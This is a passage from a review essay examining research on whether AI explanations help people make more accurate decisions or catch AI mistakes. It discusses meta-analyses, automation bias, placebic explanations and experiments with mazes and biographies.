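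Neither explaining the AI's answers nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both and more to whether people or the AI are better at the task. When people alone beat the AI, the combination did better than either, scoring 0.46 above people alone. When the AI beat people alone, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI.

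Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on every task. When classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

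Their null result on explanations is good evidence against a large general benefit but not against a small one. Some of the comparisons are between experiments that also differ in task, AI and participants. These differences are so large that chance variation between samples accounts for only about 2% of the spread in results. The researchers also suspect that explanations may matter in combination with other factors, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to check.

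### A larger sample, sorted by quality

Haag (2026) repeated the narrower comparison in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, using 27 articles containing 33 studies. (XAI means explainable AI.) People given AI support with explanations scored 0.52 higher than people working alone and 0.09 higher (interval 0.01 to 0.16) than people given AI support without explanations. The second comparison involved 7,706 participants, enough to make a gain of about one percentage point statistically significant.

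Haag then rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, including whether the researchers explained how they assigned people to groups and whether they dropped participants afterwards. In the 17 studies at low risk, the gain from explanations was only 0.05, which was not significant. The gain was 0.11 in the 12 studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in the four at high risk. Without those four, the overall gain was 0.07 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

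Haag concludes that the true contribution of explanations is probably even smaller than 0.09. This is plausible, but four studies are not many, and the pattern did not appear in the comparison with people working alone. In that comparison, the low-risk studies showed the larger effect (0.62 against 0.37), although none of the studies was at high risk.

No kind of explanation was clearly better than the others. Highlighting the features that influenced the AI added 0.11, showing similar examples added 0.07, and counterfactuals made a difference of −0.02. Only the first figure was significantly different from zero, but the three did not differ significantly from one another. Haag suggests that an explanation's value depends on how well it fits the task. A counterfactual might suit someone exploring a problem but only slow down someone who has to sort cases quickly.

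This idea is reasonable, but it has less variation to explain than the scattered results of single experiments suggest. When Haag removed five unusual estimates out of 68, the average changed only slightly, to 0.10, while the share of the spread that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%. Most of the experiments are consistent with roughly the same tiny gain, and a handful found something quite different.

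### Explanations with outcome feedback

People can learn which explanations tend to accompany good advice only if they find out whether the advice was good. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, therefore checked which of the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis gave outcome feedback, meaning that participants learned the right answers as they went along. Only 10 papers did, and they supplied 98 of the 370 effects. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

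Berger and colleagues measured synergy, their term for complementary performance, by comparing people who had AI help with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Synergy was positive (0.30, 24 effects) when people had both explanations and feedback, but negative (−0.31, 148 effects) when they had explanations without feedback. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. The researchers conclude that explanations improve synergy mainly when feedback lets people learn to check how reliable the AI is.

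The evidence for this is only correlational. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. To check this, Berger and colleagues added the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had studied to their model one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. But the interval around the 0.30 runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so synergy with explanations and feedback could be zero.

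The supplement to their paper gives a stronger reason for doubt. It lists 10 papers with feedback, only four of which included explanations. Two of those four are by Bansal and colleagues and by Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, and neither found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over AI support alone.

Synergy was negative in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, where people with explanations predicted income correctly 73% of the time and the AI 84%. It was positive in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, with or without explanations, but they had chosen questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The positive average for explanations with feedback may therefore be due more to that choice than to the explanations or the feedback.

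For three of the experiments, the published data listed each participant's decisions in order, so Berger and colleagues could look for learning directly. Participants learned to side with an AI that outperformed them, provided that the screen gave them useful signals. This is an improvement, but someone can learn that an AI is usually right without learning to recognise when it is wrong. An experiment that varied both feedback and explanations, and reported acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, could distinguish the two.

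### Why the results look inconsistent

The four meta-analyses report figures from −0.31 to 0.64, but most of the variation comes from differences in what each figure compares.

| Meta-analysis | Who had help | Compared with | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | People with explained AI | People alone | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Haag | People with explained AI | People alone | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
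| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI, explained or not | People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | People with explained AI | People with AI-only support | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag | People with explained AI | People with AI-only support | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI, explained or not | The better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
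| Berger and colleagues | People with explained AI and feedback | The better of person and AI | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Berger and colleagues | People with explained AI, no feedback | The better of person and AI | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

People helped by AI outperform unaided people by a little over half a standard deviation, whether or not the AI explains itself. Explanations add roughly a tenth of a standard deviation or less, so nearly all of the 0.52 standard deviation gain from explained AI comes from the AI's answers. People and AI together usually perform worse than the better of the two alone.

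The −0.31 is relative to the better of the person and the AI, not to people who saw the AI's answers without explanations, so it does not mean that explanations lowered anyone's accuracy.

Studies also differ in how they measure success. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much its users trust it. This is consistent with explanations having almost no effect on accuracy, since people can trust a system more without making better decisions.

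*Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* reviewed 229 texts covering trust, performance, mental workload and attitudes, and concluded that the evidence is too fragmented to say whether explanations "work" in general. That is fair for so broad a question, but it is fairly clear that adding explanations to an AI's answer hardly improves people's accuracy at classification, on average.

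This answer applies to a narrow range of tasks. Schemmer and colleagues and Haag included only classification, and Haag left out experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, which might have taught them something for the next one. Vaccaro and colleagues found that humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 on decisions, but better by 0.19 on tasks such as writing or making images. The gain is based on only 34 effects and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

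All 370 of their effects came from laboratory or online experiments in which people did one task at a time. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI Advice?* (2026), a review of research on reliance, argues that such studies largely fail to reproduce realistic decisions. An official who handles the same kind of case for years, can consult colleagues, and faces consequences for decisions might use explanations quite differently.

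### What average accuracy hides

None of the four meta-analyses separates cases in which the AI was right from cases in which it was wrong. This matters because the gains from explanations are so small. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time on a task with two options, and explanations make people accept its advice 2 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. By the accuracy formula, their accuracy rises by 1 percentage point, which is about the size of Haag's pooled gain. Slightly greater agreement could therefore account for that entire gain, and we cannot tell from the pooled figures whether it does.

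An average near zero can also hide large changes. In an experiment by Carton and colleagues, which Schemmer and colleagues included, people judged whether online comments were toxic while an AI highlighted the offending passages. The highlights left accuracy almost unchanged at about 52%, but they tended to make people miss more toxic comments and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. Carton and colleagues suggest that readers focused on the highlighted text and neglected the rest.

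The insulin experiment supplied the largest gain in Schemmer and colleagues' analysis, but its own researchers found no significant difference in performance between people with and without explanations. They did find that people with explanations followed the AI significantly more often, though that measure did not separate correct advice from incorrect advice.

Some recent experiments report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people follow the AI more often, largely in cases where it was wrong, and accuracy hardly changed.

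Appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people accept right advice or override wrong advice, can be a misleading measure. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations with an AI that drew on several types of data. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data.

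The researchers warn against reading this as better discernment. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. But they found no measurable drop in how often people overrode wrong advice, so these explanations did not clearly do harm.

### Heat maps and automation bias

Reviews that describe studies one by one, without averaging them, show more of this detail. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, examined 68 user studies of saliency maps, which are heat maps of images. Of the 47 that compared the maps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 14 found a harm and 33 found no effect, with some studies counted more than once because they reported several results. Müller warns against reading much into percentages based on these counts, since a study with a general benefit and a harm in one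 condition counts equally towards both. The review also set no minimum standard of quality, and only about half of the studies reported statistical tests.

Whether heat maps helped depended on what people were using them for. When the task was to understand the AI, for example to notice that it relied on a misleading pattern in its data, maps often helped, usually most when the AI was wrong. But in one study, people with maps sometimes failed to recognise whether the AI had relied on the picture or on its caption. When the task was to classify the image, maps seldom helped, and only on cases the AI had got right. A heat map can therefore help an engineer find faults in a system but be a poor tool for a user who needs to catch its mistakes one case at a time.

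In several studies, maps made people agree with the AI more without making them more accurate. In one, maps made people agree more often with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones. Confidence information is meant to have the opposite effect, and the overall agreement rate would not have shown this pattern.

Research on automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over one's own judgment even when better information is available, shows how much wrong advice can reduce accuracy. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies, 11 of them in healthcare, with 19,774 participants in total. In one study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with an AI's help. When the AI's rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the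 most experienced. Losses this large barely affect users' average scores if the AI is rarely wrong.

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. In one study, explanations made people more confident in themselves but did not correct the bias that came from first seeing the AI do well. In another, explanations in several formats did not significantly improve people's ability to spot wrong recommendations.

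However, Romeo and Conti searched for studies of automation bias and overreliance, so their collection cannot show how common either is. They also excluded conference papers, and with them much of the computer-science research on explanations, including Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Even within their collection, three studies found no automation bias. In one, on employment decisions about teachers, people did not defer to the AI in general but were more likely to follow its advice when it matched their stereotypes about ethnic minorities.

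## Why do people accept wrong answers that come with reasons?

In several of these experiments, people who saw reasons for an AI's wrong answer accepted it more often than people who saw only the answer. Researchers have proposed various causes. People may take the mere presence of a reason as a sign that the AI is competent. Following the AI's reasoning may make its conclusion seem more likely. People may think they understand the AI better than they do, or know too little about the subject to see what is wrong with its reasoning. They may also feel that the decision is the AI's responsibility rather than their own.

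These causes should produce different results. If reasons simply persuade, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones should hardly change. If people accept wrong answers because they miss particular errors, they should do so most on subjects they know little about. Few experiments can distinguish between the two causes. Several measured only something close to the proposed cause, such as how well people think they understand an AI, so its link to accepting wrong answers is an inference.

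### Reasons with nothing in them

The idea that any reason will do comes from an experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to use a library photocopier ahead of other people. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which applies to anyone using a photocopier.

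Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people each planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty, or "placebic", ones, for example that the recommendation would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Ten saw real ones, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

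Nobody in the first group chose the salad, while four people did in each of the groups that saw empty or real explanations. Two people in the first group agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and ten who saw real ones.

This experiment is the most direct test of the idea because it varied the content of the reason itself. But it was very small, and the paper reported no significance tests. A difference of four to zero between two groups of ten has a p-value of about 0.09. The supposedly empty explanation also promised a better result. All four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise. Salad is also hardly a wrong answer for someone on a diet, so the experiment tests whether people follow a recommendation, not whether they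 miss mistakes.

Lai and Tan's random heat maps made people follow an AI's verdicts on hotel reviews more often, which is better evidence that reasons can persuade without content. But bad reasons don't always persuade as well as good ones, so the presence of a reason isn't all that matters. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people in an image-classification experiment underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some people saw "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked, and a smaller share of them followed the AI than of those who saw no explanation.

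Empty reasons may persuade only people who cannot tell that they are empty, which would reconcile these results. Lai and Tan's participants were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little idea which words should be highlighted. But almost everyone can see that a heat map for a picture of a cat should highlight part of the cat, and many people have opinions about Eurovision songs, so they can more easily recognize an empty reason in those cases.

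### How much of a reason people read

People can also accept an empty reason because they don't read it. The same research group found this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025). They asked people to predict, from grades, family background and tuition debts, whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants decided alone, saw the suggestion of an AI that was right on 11 of the 15 cases, and decided again. One group saw no explanation. The others saw which facts had counted towards the suggestion, shown as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or text.

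In the later rounds of the study, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling the reader to pick the wrong option. Only 13% picked it. People who decided within a few seconds were as accurate as those who took longer, which counts against the researchers' first interpretation, that nearly everyone was careless. The instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what every participant had already chosen, and people generally spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them. Some may also have read the instruction and decided not to follow it. So the test shows that people skim reasons for what they already believe, which is sensible when checking takes effort, but it doesn't show how they treat reasons for something they doubt.

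When the AI disagreed with the 283 people who remained in the sample, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Compared with no explanation, the text explanation multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and the bar chart by 4.9, while the highlights had no significant effect. All three formats conveyed the same kind of information, so the format must have been part of what persuaded people.

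People with no experience of AI who read the text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them almost equally often in both cases. Among people with experience of AI, the figures were 51% and 37%. But Spillner and colleagues added the text and the bar chart in a second round, after replacing the simulated AI with a real model, so the groups saw different explanations and perhaps different mistakes. They present these results as exploratory and did not test the difference between right and wrong suggestions for each format.

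### Supposing that a claim is true

Reading an explanation carefully may itself make people more confident in a wrong answer. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that something was true after explaining why it might be true or imagining how it might happen. Koehler proposes that people doing this temporarily assume the claim and ask how plausibly it fits the evidence. For example, someone who has to explain why a certain team might win the league starts by assuming that it wins, and finds that its good defence and easy fixtures fit. Koehler argues that any task that makes people treat a claim as if it were true is enough to raise their confidence in it. This differs from confirmation bias, because people need not have believed the claim beforehand.

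This could apply to AI advice. To follow an argument that the answer is C, a reader has to suppose for a while that it is C. That would explain why participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong answers to law questions when they read arguments for them. It would also explain the pilot in which people who saw reasons for two answers accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes but also fewer of its correct answers. If each argument makes its own conclusion more convincing, a second argument will weaken the effect of the first, whether or not the first was right.

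Applying Koehler's mechanism to AI advice is still an inference. Koehler's participants came up with the reasons themselves, and people who are given reasons by an AI may consider them with more detachment. None of the experiments on AI advice measured whether readers had supposed the answer to be true. We would expect the same results on law questions if people simply assumed that an AI that gives arguments knows the subject. If explanations raised acceptance just as much when people could see that there was an explanation but could not read it, Koehler's mechanism would be unnecessary to explain the results.

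### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand how things work until they have to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as crossbows and natural phenomena such as tides, and people lowered their ratings after trying to explain them. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who read AI explanations (*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, 2021).

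In one study, an AI predicted the risk that a borrower would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with red cells marking facts that raised the predicted risk and blue cells marking facts that lowered it. They could draw new samples and try out invented borrowers. Then they wrote down how the AI worked, predicted its output in eight test questions, and saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. The researchers supervised 40 people by video call, and another 107 worked alone online. Only the online group also rated its understanding before seeing any explanations.

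| Rating of own understanding (1 to 7) | Online, alone (107) | Supervised (40) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After the test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing the test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online group got 2.66 of the eight questions right and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Both groups had learned something, but much less than they thought. The supervised group noticed this when they had to write an explanation, as in the original research. The online group, who spent less than half as long with the table, noticed only when they saw their results.

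The rise from 4.33 to 4.75 is weaker evidence that explanations caused the overconfidence. Everyone saw the predictions before the explanations, so the extra time alone may have raised the ratings, and people already rated their understanding above the middle of the scale before seeing any explanation. It is also unsurprising that people think less of their understanding after learning that they got five of eight questions wrong.

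More importantly, participants in this experiment did not accept or reject any advice. Chromik and colleagues measured the illusion itself, so the idea that people who have it accept more wrong answers is a guess. It is plausible, because someone who feels she understands how an AI works has less reason to examine a particular answer. But she may also feel entitled to overrule the AI.

### Where the reader's own knowledge runs out

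People can use reasons to spot an error only if they know enough to recognise it. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 participants, most of whom had often used AI tools, to think aloud while deciding, so that the researchers could hear their reasoning when they gave in to the AI. Participants either judged whether a person earned over $50,000 or guessed someone's profession from an online biography. They decided 16 cases alone, then the same cases again with an AI that was right on 10 of them.

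For half of the cases, the AI's answer came with a feature explanation, either a bar chart or highlighted words. For the other half, it came with two similar past cases, each shown with the AI's prediction and the correct answer.

People drew on three kinds of intuition, meaning beliefs and rules of thumb they already held. Some had a strong feeling about the answer itself. One participant, who knew something about haulage, thought truck drivers earned more than the AI predicted and ignored its answer. Some had views about which facts should matter and compared them with the explanation. Others knew something about the weaknesses of AI systems, such as gender bias. When all of these intuitions were weak, people tended to defer to the AI. One participant who knew little about the occupation studied the bars in the explanation for a long time, saw nothing implausible, and went along with the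 AI.

When people had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, those shown feature explanations kept their right answer in 13 of 31 cases. In 8 of the other 18, they said they had little idea of the answer. In 6, they found the explanation agreeable, sometimes after looking at only part of it. In the last 4, they disagreed with the explanation but followed the AI anyway. Something else, perhaps trust in the AI, outweighed their intuition in those 4 cases, so a lack of contrary intuition doesn't explain every error people accept.

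When people saw similar past cases, they kept their right answer 24 times out of 38. In 13 of those 24, the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, which gave people a reason to doubt it that didn't depend on knowing the subject. Accuracy with past cases was about 71% on both tasks, compared with about 60% for people alone and 62.5% for the AI. With feature explanations, accuracy was 61% on the income task and 64% on the professions task. Some participants complained that highlights interfered with their own reading of a biography, and one said the highlights made them "think less".

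This is the closest any of these experiments comes to observing the cause, although people don't always know why they decide as they do. The sample is small, and Chen and colleagues ask readers to look at the trends and not the p-values. The study also had no condition in which people saw the AI's answer without an explanation. When the AI was wrong, people did worse with feature explanations than alone, but the AI's answer by itself could have caused this. The comparison between the two types of explanation is fairer, but the past cases came with their true answers, which the feature explanations lacked.

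### Trust in the AI, and whose decision it is

Four of the deferrals in Chen and colleagues' study suggest that people sometimes follow an AI despite its reasons. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues propose that explanations could encourage this by making the AI seem more competent, or by making it seem like the one deciding, so that the person feels less need to check.

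In one experiment, 200 online workers judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's help. About half of them also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's estimate. The AI had been 98% accurate in testing, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right on only half of the cars. Participants got no feedback. Afterwards they answered questions about how well they could follow the AI's reasoning (perceived transparency), how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

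People who saw explanations reported more transparency. The researchers fitted a statistical model to see how perceived transparency related to the number of times a person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The model linked perceived transparency to more of these switches through some paths and to fewer through others.

| Path from perceived transparency to giving up right answers | Estimated effect |
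|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer right answers. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and each of these was associated with giving up more right answers. Together, these two harmful associations outweighed the helpful one, so overall, people who found the AI more transparent gave up more right answers.

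Matschak and colleagues' experiment gives little causal support to this story, which would explain why explanations sometimes help and sometimes hurt. They randomized only whether people saw explanations, and that made little difference to anything except perceived transparency. The correlation between seeing explanations and giving up right answers was 0.105, which in a sample of 200 has a p-value of about 0.14. The correlations with trust and responsibility were about 0.10 each, which could also be due to chance. Multiplying the effect of explanations on perceived transparency (0.192) by the total in the table gives an effect of about 0.03, which is close to zero.

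The paths come from survey answers that people gave after judging all 12 cars. Someone who had often followed the AI might well conclude afterwards that it must be competent and partly responsible, in which case reliance would have caused the trust. A proper test of the proposal would have to vary responsibility itself, for instance by telling only some participants that they will have to defend their decisions.

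In the study by Matschak and colleagues, perceived transparency had almost the same total effect on switching to the AI's right answers (0.174) as on switching to its wrong ones (0.173). They also argue that explanations mainly increase harmful reliance, because no single path to accepting the AI's right answers was significant, but the similar total effects look more like general persuasion. On average, participants gained 0.6 right answers by switching to the AI's answers and lost 1.0, as one might expect with an AI that is no more accurate than a coin flip.

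### When people like the reasons and act the same

An experiment with hospital staff fits poorly with most of these accounts. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, asked 12 ward managers or assistant managers and 4 nurses to improve a month's shift plan. The software suggested six changes, such as giving a nurse a day off when a shift was overstaffed, and participants accepted or declined each one. Everyone did this once with a short reason under each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without reasons.

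Most participants spoke well of the reasons, and several said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. But they accepted 4.50 suggestions out of six with reasons and 4.44 without, and were about equally confident in their decisions either way. Eye-tracking glasses showed that, with reasons, the typical share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%, and the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%.

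Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the reasons reassured people and took the place of checking the plan, much like Eiband and colleagues' placebic explanations. That may be so, but reassurance should make people accept more advice, and the study found no such increase. The shift in gaze may also have happened only because there was more text to read beside the advice. Three people didn't notice the reasons, and with 16 participants the study could have missed a modest change in acceptance.

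The researchers did not score the suggestions as right or wrong, so judgment could have been better or worse even though acceptance was equal. Planners who spend less time on the plan might accept the same number of suggestions but choose the wrong ones. Including a few suggestions that clearly conflict with the plan would show whether people who read the reasons are less likely to catch the conflicts.

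## When do explanations help people catch mistakes?

In several of the experiments above, people caught an AI's mistake when its explanation gave them something to check. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study, for example, often overruled the AI after seeing that it had misjudged two similar cases. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation leads to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer with less effort than solving the problem would take. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider this ease of verification more important than faithfulness.

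### Finding an answer and checking one

Suppose an AI says that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Someone who sees only this answer must solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI also draws the route, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science, such as colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take a very long time, but anyone can check one by looking at each connection once.

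Now suppose the AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists his age and past convictions as the main reasons. The prediction may be wrong even if the reasons are sensible, and nothing on the screen can show whether it is, because the outcome lies in the future. Bad reasons don't prove the prediction wrong either, so a person who notices them may reject a correct answer. At best, she has to make her own prediction from scratch.

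The same format of explanation can let people verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia lets a reader verify where Einstein was born. Highlighted words of praise in a film review don't show that the review is positive, because the reader still has to know what the rest of it says.

The potential gain from verification is large. If a person can always tell whether the AI is right, she can accept its right answers and solve the remaining cases herself. Her accuracy is then p + (1 − p)·h, where p is the AI's accuracy and h is her own accuracy on the cases it gets wrong. Fok and Weld describe an AI that classifies only 10% of images correctly. With its help, someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82%, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%. An AI that was right 75% of the time would raise the second person's accuracy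 to 87.5%. These calculations assume that people do as well on the AI's failures as on other cases, which is optimistic because cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too.

People can sometimes check an AI's explanation without learning whether its answer is right. If the route an AI draws through a maze crosses a wall, its reason is bad, but the exit may still be reachable by another route. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that an explanation would help with this question if it showed the shortest route to each exit.

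To support their argument, they list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answer, and people with AI help did not achieve complementary performance. In five, people could use the explanations to verify the answer, and they achieved complementary performance. These five tasks were trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions on which people could interact with the AI. In the other three, which include Bansal and colleagues' two tasks, people achieved complementary performance without verifiable explanations, but the AI's answer and confidence alone were enough to produce it.

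This perfect split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and they don't describe a systematic search for studies. A better test would vary how easy an explanation is to check while keeping the task the same.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran this kind of test with 731 online workers. They start from a cost-benefit model. A person who receives an AI's suggestion can solve the problem alone, check the suggestion, or accept it, and picks the option that seems to offer the best trade-off between the time and effort it takes and the chance of a reward. On this view, people choose to over-rely on AI when checking doesn't seem worth the effort. The researchers suggest that explanations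 made no difference in earlier experiments because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

The model predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance more when the task is harder and when the explanation is easier to check. It also predicts that people will accept fewer of the AI's mistakes when right answers pay more.

Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was reachable. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). A simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time, and people working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it. The AI gave six wrong answers in 30 mazes to those with easy and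 medium mazes, and three in 15 to those with hard mazes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues report their comparisons as estimates from a statistical model, apparently in log-odds. The table shows them converted to odds ratios. For example, if people accept 50% of wrong answers under one condition and 85% under another, the odds ratio is about 5.7.

| Mazes | Condition with more overreliance | Compared with | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
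|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Answer only | Highlighted route | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Medium | Answer only | Highlighted route | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Hard | Answer only | Highlighted route | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Hard, with bonuses | Answer only | Highlighted route | 11.8 | 5.6 to 28.8 |
| Medium | Written directions | Highlighted route | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Hard | Written directions | Highlighted route | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
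| Hard | Bonus of 1 cent | Bonus of 50 cents | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

On hard mazes, the highlighted route clearly reduced overreliance on the AI, and the bonus study replicated the result. People who saw the route also solved more of the hard mazes than people who saw only the answer. Becoming more sceptical of everything the AI told them would have lowered their accuracy, because the AI was usually right. This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can help people tell when an AI is right and when it is wrong.

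The evidence that the benefit of explanations depends on difficulty is weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations make no difference on easy mazes, but the interval is wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. The intervals for medium and hard mazes also overlap, and different people worked on each.

The written directions listed each step, such as "left, up, right, up". They contained the same information as the highlighted route, but people had to trace them through the maze. People who saw them accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation, at every level of difficulty. So merely showing an explanation did not increase overreliance here, unlike in the experiments with random heat maps.

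The researchers then tried to make mistakes as obvious as possible. For 16 people, the highlighted route stopped where it hit a wall. For another 15, it continued past the wall in blue, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. The exact rate is uncertain, because these 15 people probably faced about 45 wrong answers between them and were compared with people from the earlier studies. More importantly, the blue line marks the AI's mistake, and a program that can tell where a route breaks the rules could reject the answer without asking a person. The result shows that people will not accept an answer they know to be wrong, but most AI systems cannot mark their own mistakes.

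In the bonus study, 114 people earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher, as the model predicts.

A final study of 76 people measured how much they valued an explanation. They repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. They valued a highlighted route about 17 credits more for medium mazes than for easy ones, and about 19 credits more than written directions. These differences amount to about 2 cents on a medium maze. They may partly reflect the time a highlighted route saves, whether or not people use it to check the answer.

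Before using mazes, which suit the theory unusually well, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the relevant words highlighted. They saw no large effect and stopped early. They think the highlights saved little effort because even the long passages were easy to skim. This is plausible, and at least 7 of 17 people in one group said they had skimmed, scanned or searched. But Fok and Weld count questions about Wikipedia among the tasks where explanations help. Unless researchers measure the effort of checking in advance, they can use the cost-benefit model to explain almost any disappointing result by supposing that checking took too much effort.

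The maze explanations were also ideal ones that the researchers wrote themselves. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques for making explanations that are much easier to check than the task itself, and that "maybe we need to build some."

### Hard to solve or hard to judge

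Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found what looks like the opposite pattern. In their study, 200 people read short biographies and chose the profession of the person described from a list of five. They all saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw which words counted most for and against it.

The researchers measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it when deciding alone. On 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, highlights reduced overreliance when the decision was easy. The benefit shrank as decisions got harder, and on the hardest ones, people with highlights accepted slightly more of the AI's mistakes.

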